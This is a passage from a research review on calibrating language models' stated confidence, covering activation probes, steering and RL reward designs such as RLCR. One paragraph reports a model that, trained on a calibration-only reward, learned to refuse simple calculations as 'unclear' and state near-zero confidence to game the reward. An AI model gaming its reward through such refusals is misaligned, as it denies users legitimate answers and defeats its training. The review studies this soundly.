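| 7 billion | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The largest model solved about 77% of the programming tasks, so an overconfident probe could have been off by at most 23 points on average. The probe's ECE of 0.71 therefore means that it gave almost every solution a confidence near zero. It also ranked solutions less well on programming, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 on maths. A developer who tested the probe only on maths would have found it better calibrated and better at ranking than the model's stated confidence, but on programming the untrained model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.22.

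### Does stated confidence report an internal state?

The third criterion, interpretability, concerns what a confidence value refers to and what it is based on. When a model outputs "90%", the number could reflect an internal estimate of whether the answer is right, or it could just be a number that people tend to write in similar contexts.

Miao and Ungar trained two linear probes on the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicts how often a model solves a problem over 50 attempts, and the other predicts the confidence that the model states. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Both probes worked. In one model, the projection onto the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. But the two directions were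 almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Miao and Ungar conclude that the activations contain the information needed to state confidence accurately, but that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have identical outputs, even though their weights are perpendicular. The stronger evidence is that stated confidence was badly calibrated on the same kind of maths problem for which activations predicted accuracy well.

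The researchers also took the difference between the model's average activations at high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference between those at high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two differences were slightly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they were opposed, with a similarity of −0.63. The researchers attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But the prompt asked for the confidence rating first, and they measured the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the opposition.

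A model might also use its confidence without stating it well. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, wording or topic. Three other models behaved similarly.

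GPT-4o made poor use of this information, though. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so if it had abstained on the 57% of questions with the lowest confidence, more than 80% of its original answers to the remaining questions would have been right.

To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues added a "confidence" direction to the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it answered. Abstention fell to 7.0% when they steered towards high confidence and rose to 66.5% when they steered the other way. But they had found this direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred giving its best answer over abstaining and questions where it barely did, so steering along it should almost automatically change how often the model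 abstains, whether or not it represents confidence. Confidence recorded before abstaining was possible also predicts later abstention. That finding doesn't have this problem, but it is a correlation.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. It was worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, and the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and token probabilities, but the information about each was largely separate.

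Both studies suggest that stated confidence reflects something inside the model, but not its best estimate of whether its answer is correct. In Yona and colleagues' terms, the statement may be faithful but wrong. A user who sees "90%" can take it as some evidence of how the model would behave if allowed to abstain, and as weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The experiments used small or older models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

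If the information is there, one can try to make the model state it. Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the chance of success for each maths problem, then shifted the activations so that the model would state roughly that number. This reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The model in effect states the probe's estimate, so its statements can be no better than the probe when the questions change.

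### Training models to state calibrated confidence

A more direct approach is to reward a model during training for stating the right probability. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, and training makes responses with a high reward more likely. A common reward, used in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), combines accuracy with the Brier score:

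reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by stating the true chance p that its answer is right. The reward it then expects is p², so it also gains by being right more often.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions using the same formula in a different form. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the model learned more than to lower its confidence on every question. The share of its errors stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

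They also trained a model to write a marker for "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Ignoring a penalty for repeating the marker, writing it earns more on average if 3.5p is more than 5p − 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is true when p is below 4/7, so if a model learned the scoring perfectly, "uncertain" would mean that its answer had less than about a 57% chance of being right. In practice, the marker appeared with 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0% before training.

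The accuracy term in the reward is essential. Li and colleagues trained a model for accuracy first and then for calibration alone. The calibration reward compared the model's stated confidence with its share of right answers in a group of attempts at the same question. The model learned to refuse to answer. When asked for a simple calculation, it wrote that the instruction was unclear and stated a confidence of 0.005. This response received an almost perfect calibration reward because the share of right answers is easy to predict when every attempt fails. Training for both aims at once, with separate rewards for the confidence and the answer, prevented the refusals.

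Another difficulty is that a model can learn only from the confidence values it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. The strength of the training signal for a value is proportional to how often the model states it:

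change for value i = π_i × (u_i − J),

where π_i is the probability of stating value i, u_i is the expected reward for it and J is the average reward over all values. If a model says "95%" in 98% of its responses to some kind of question, every other value together gets at most a fiftieth of the attempts, and the model is slow to discover that "40%" would earn more. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

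The remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for a right answer is halfway between the success rate on that question and 1, and the target for a wrong answer is halfway between the success rate and 0. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 0.6, which equals the success rate, so average confidence on each question stays unbiased. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for every target value, and learns to imitate the reasoning only where it led to a right answer.

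Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with five kinds of reinforcement learning, all using maths problems. The table shows RLCR's averages over eight maths tests and eight tests of other subjects.

| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.732 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
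| Wider range first, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

Training for accuracy alone barely changed calibration on maths and worsened it elsewhere. The first stage lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five kinds of reinforcement learning, without reducing accuracy.

Calibration learned on maths carried over only partly to other subjects. Even with the first stage, all five methods had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 on the other tests. Li and colleagues used maths problems to train a 3-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before answering. Its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on programming tasks.
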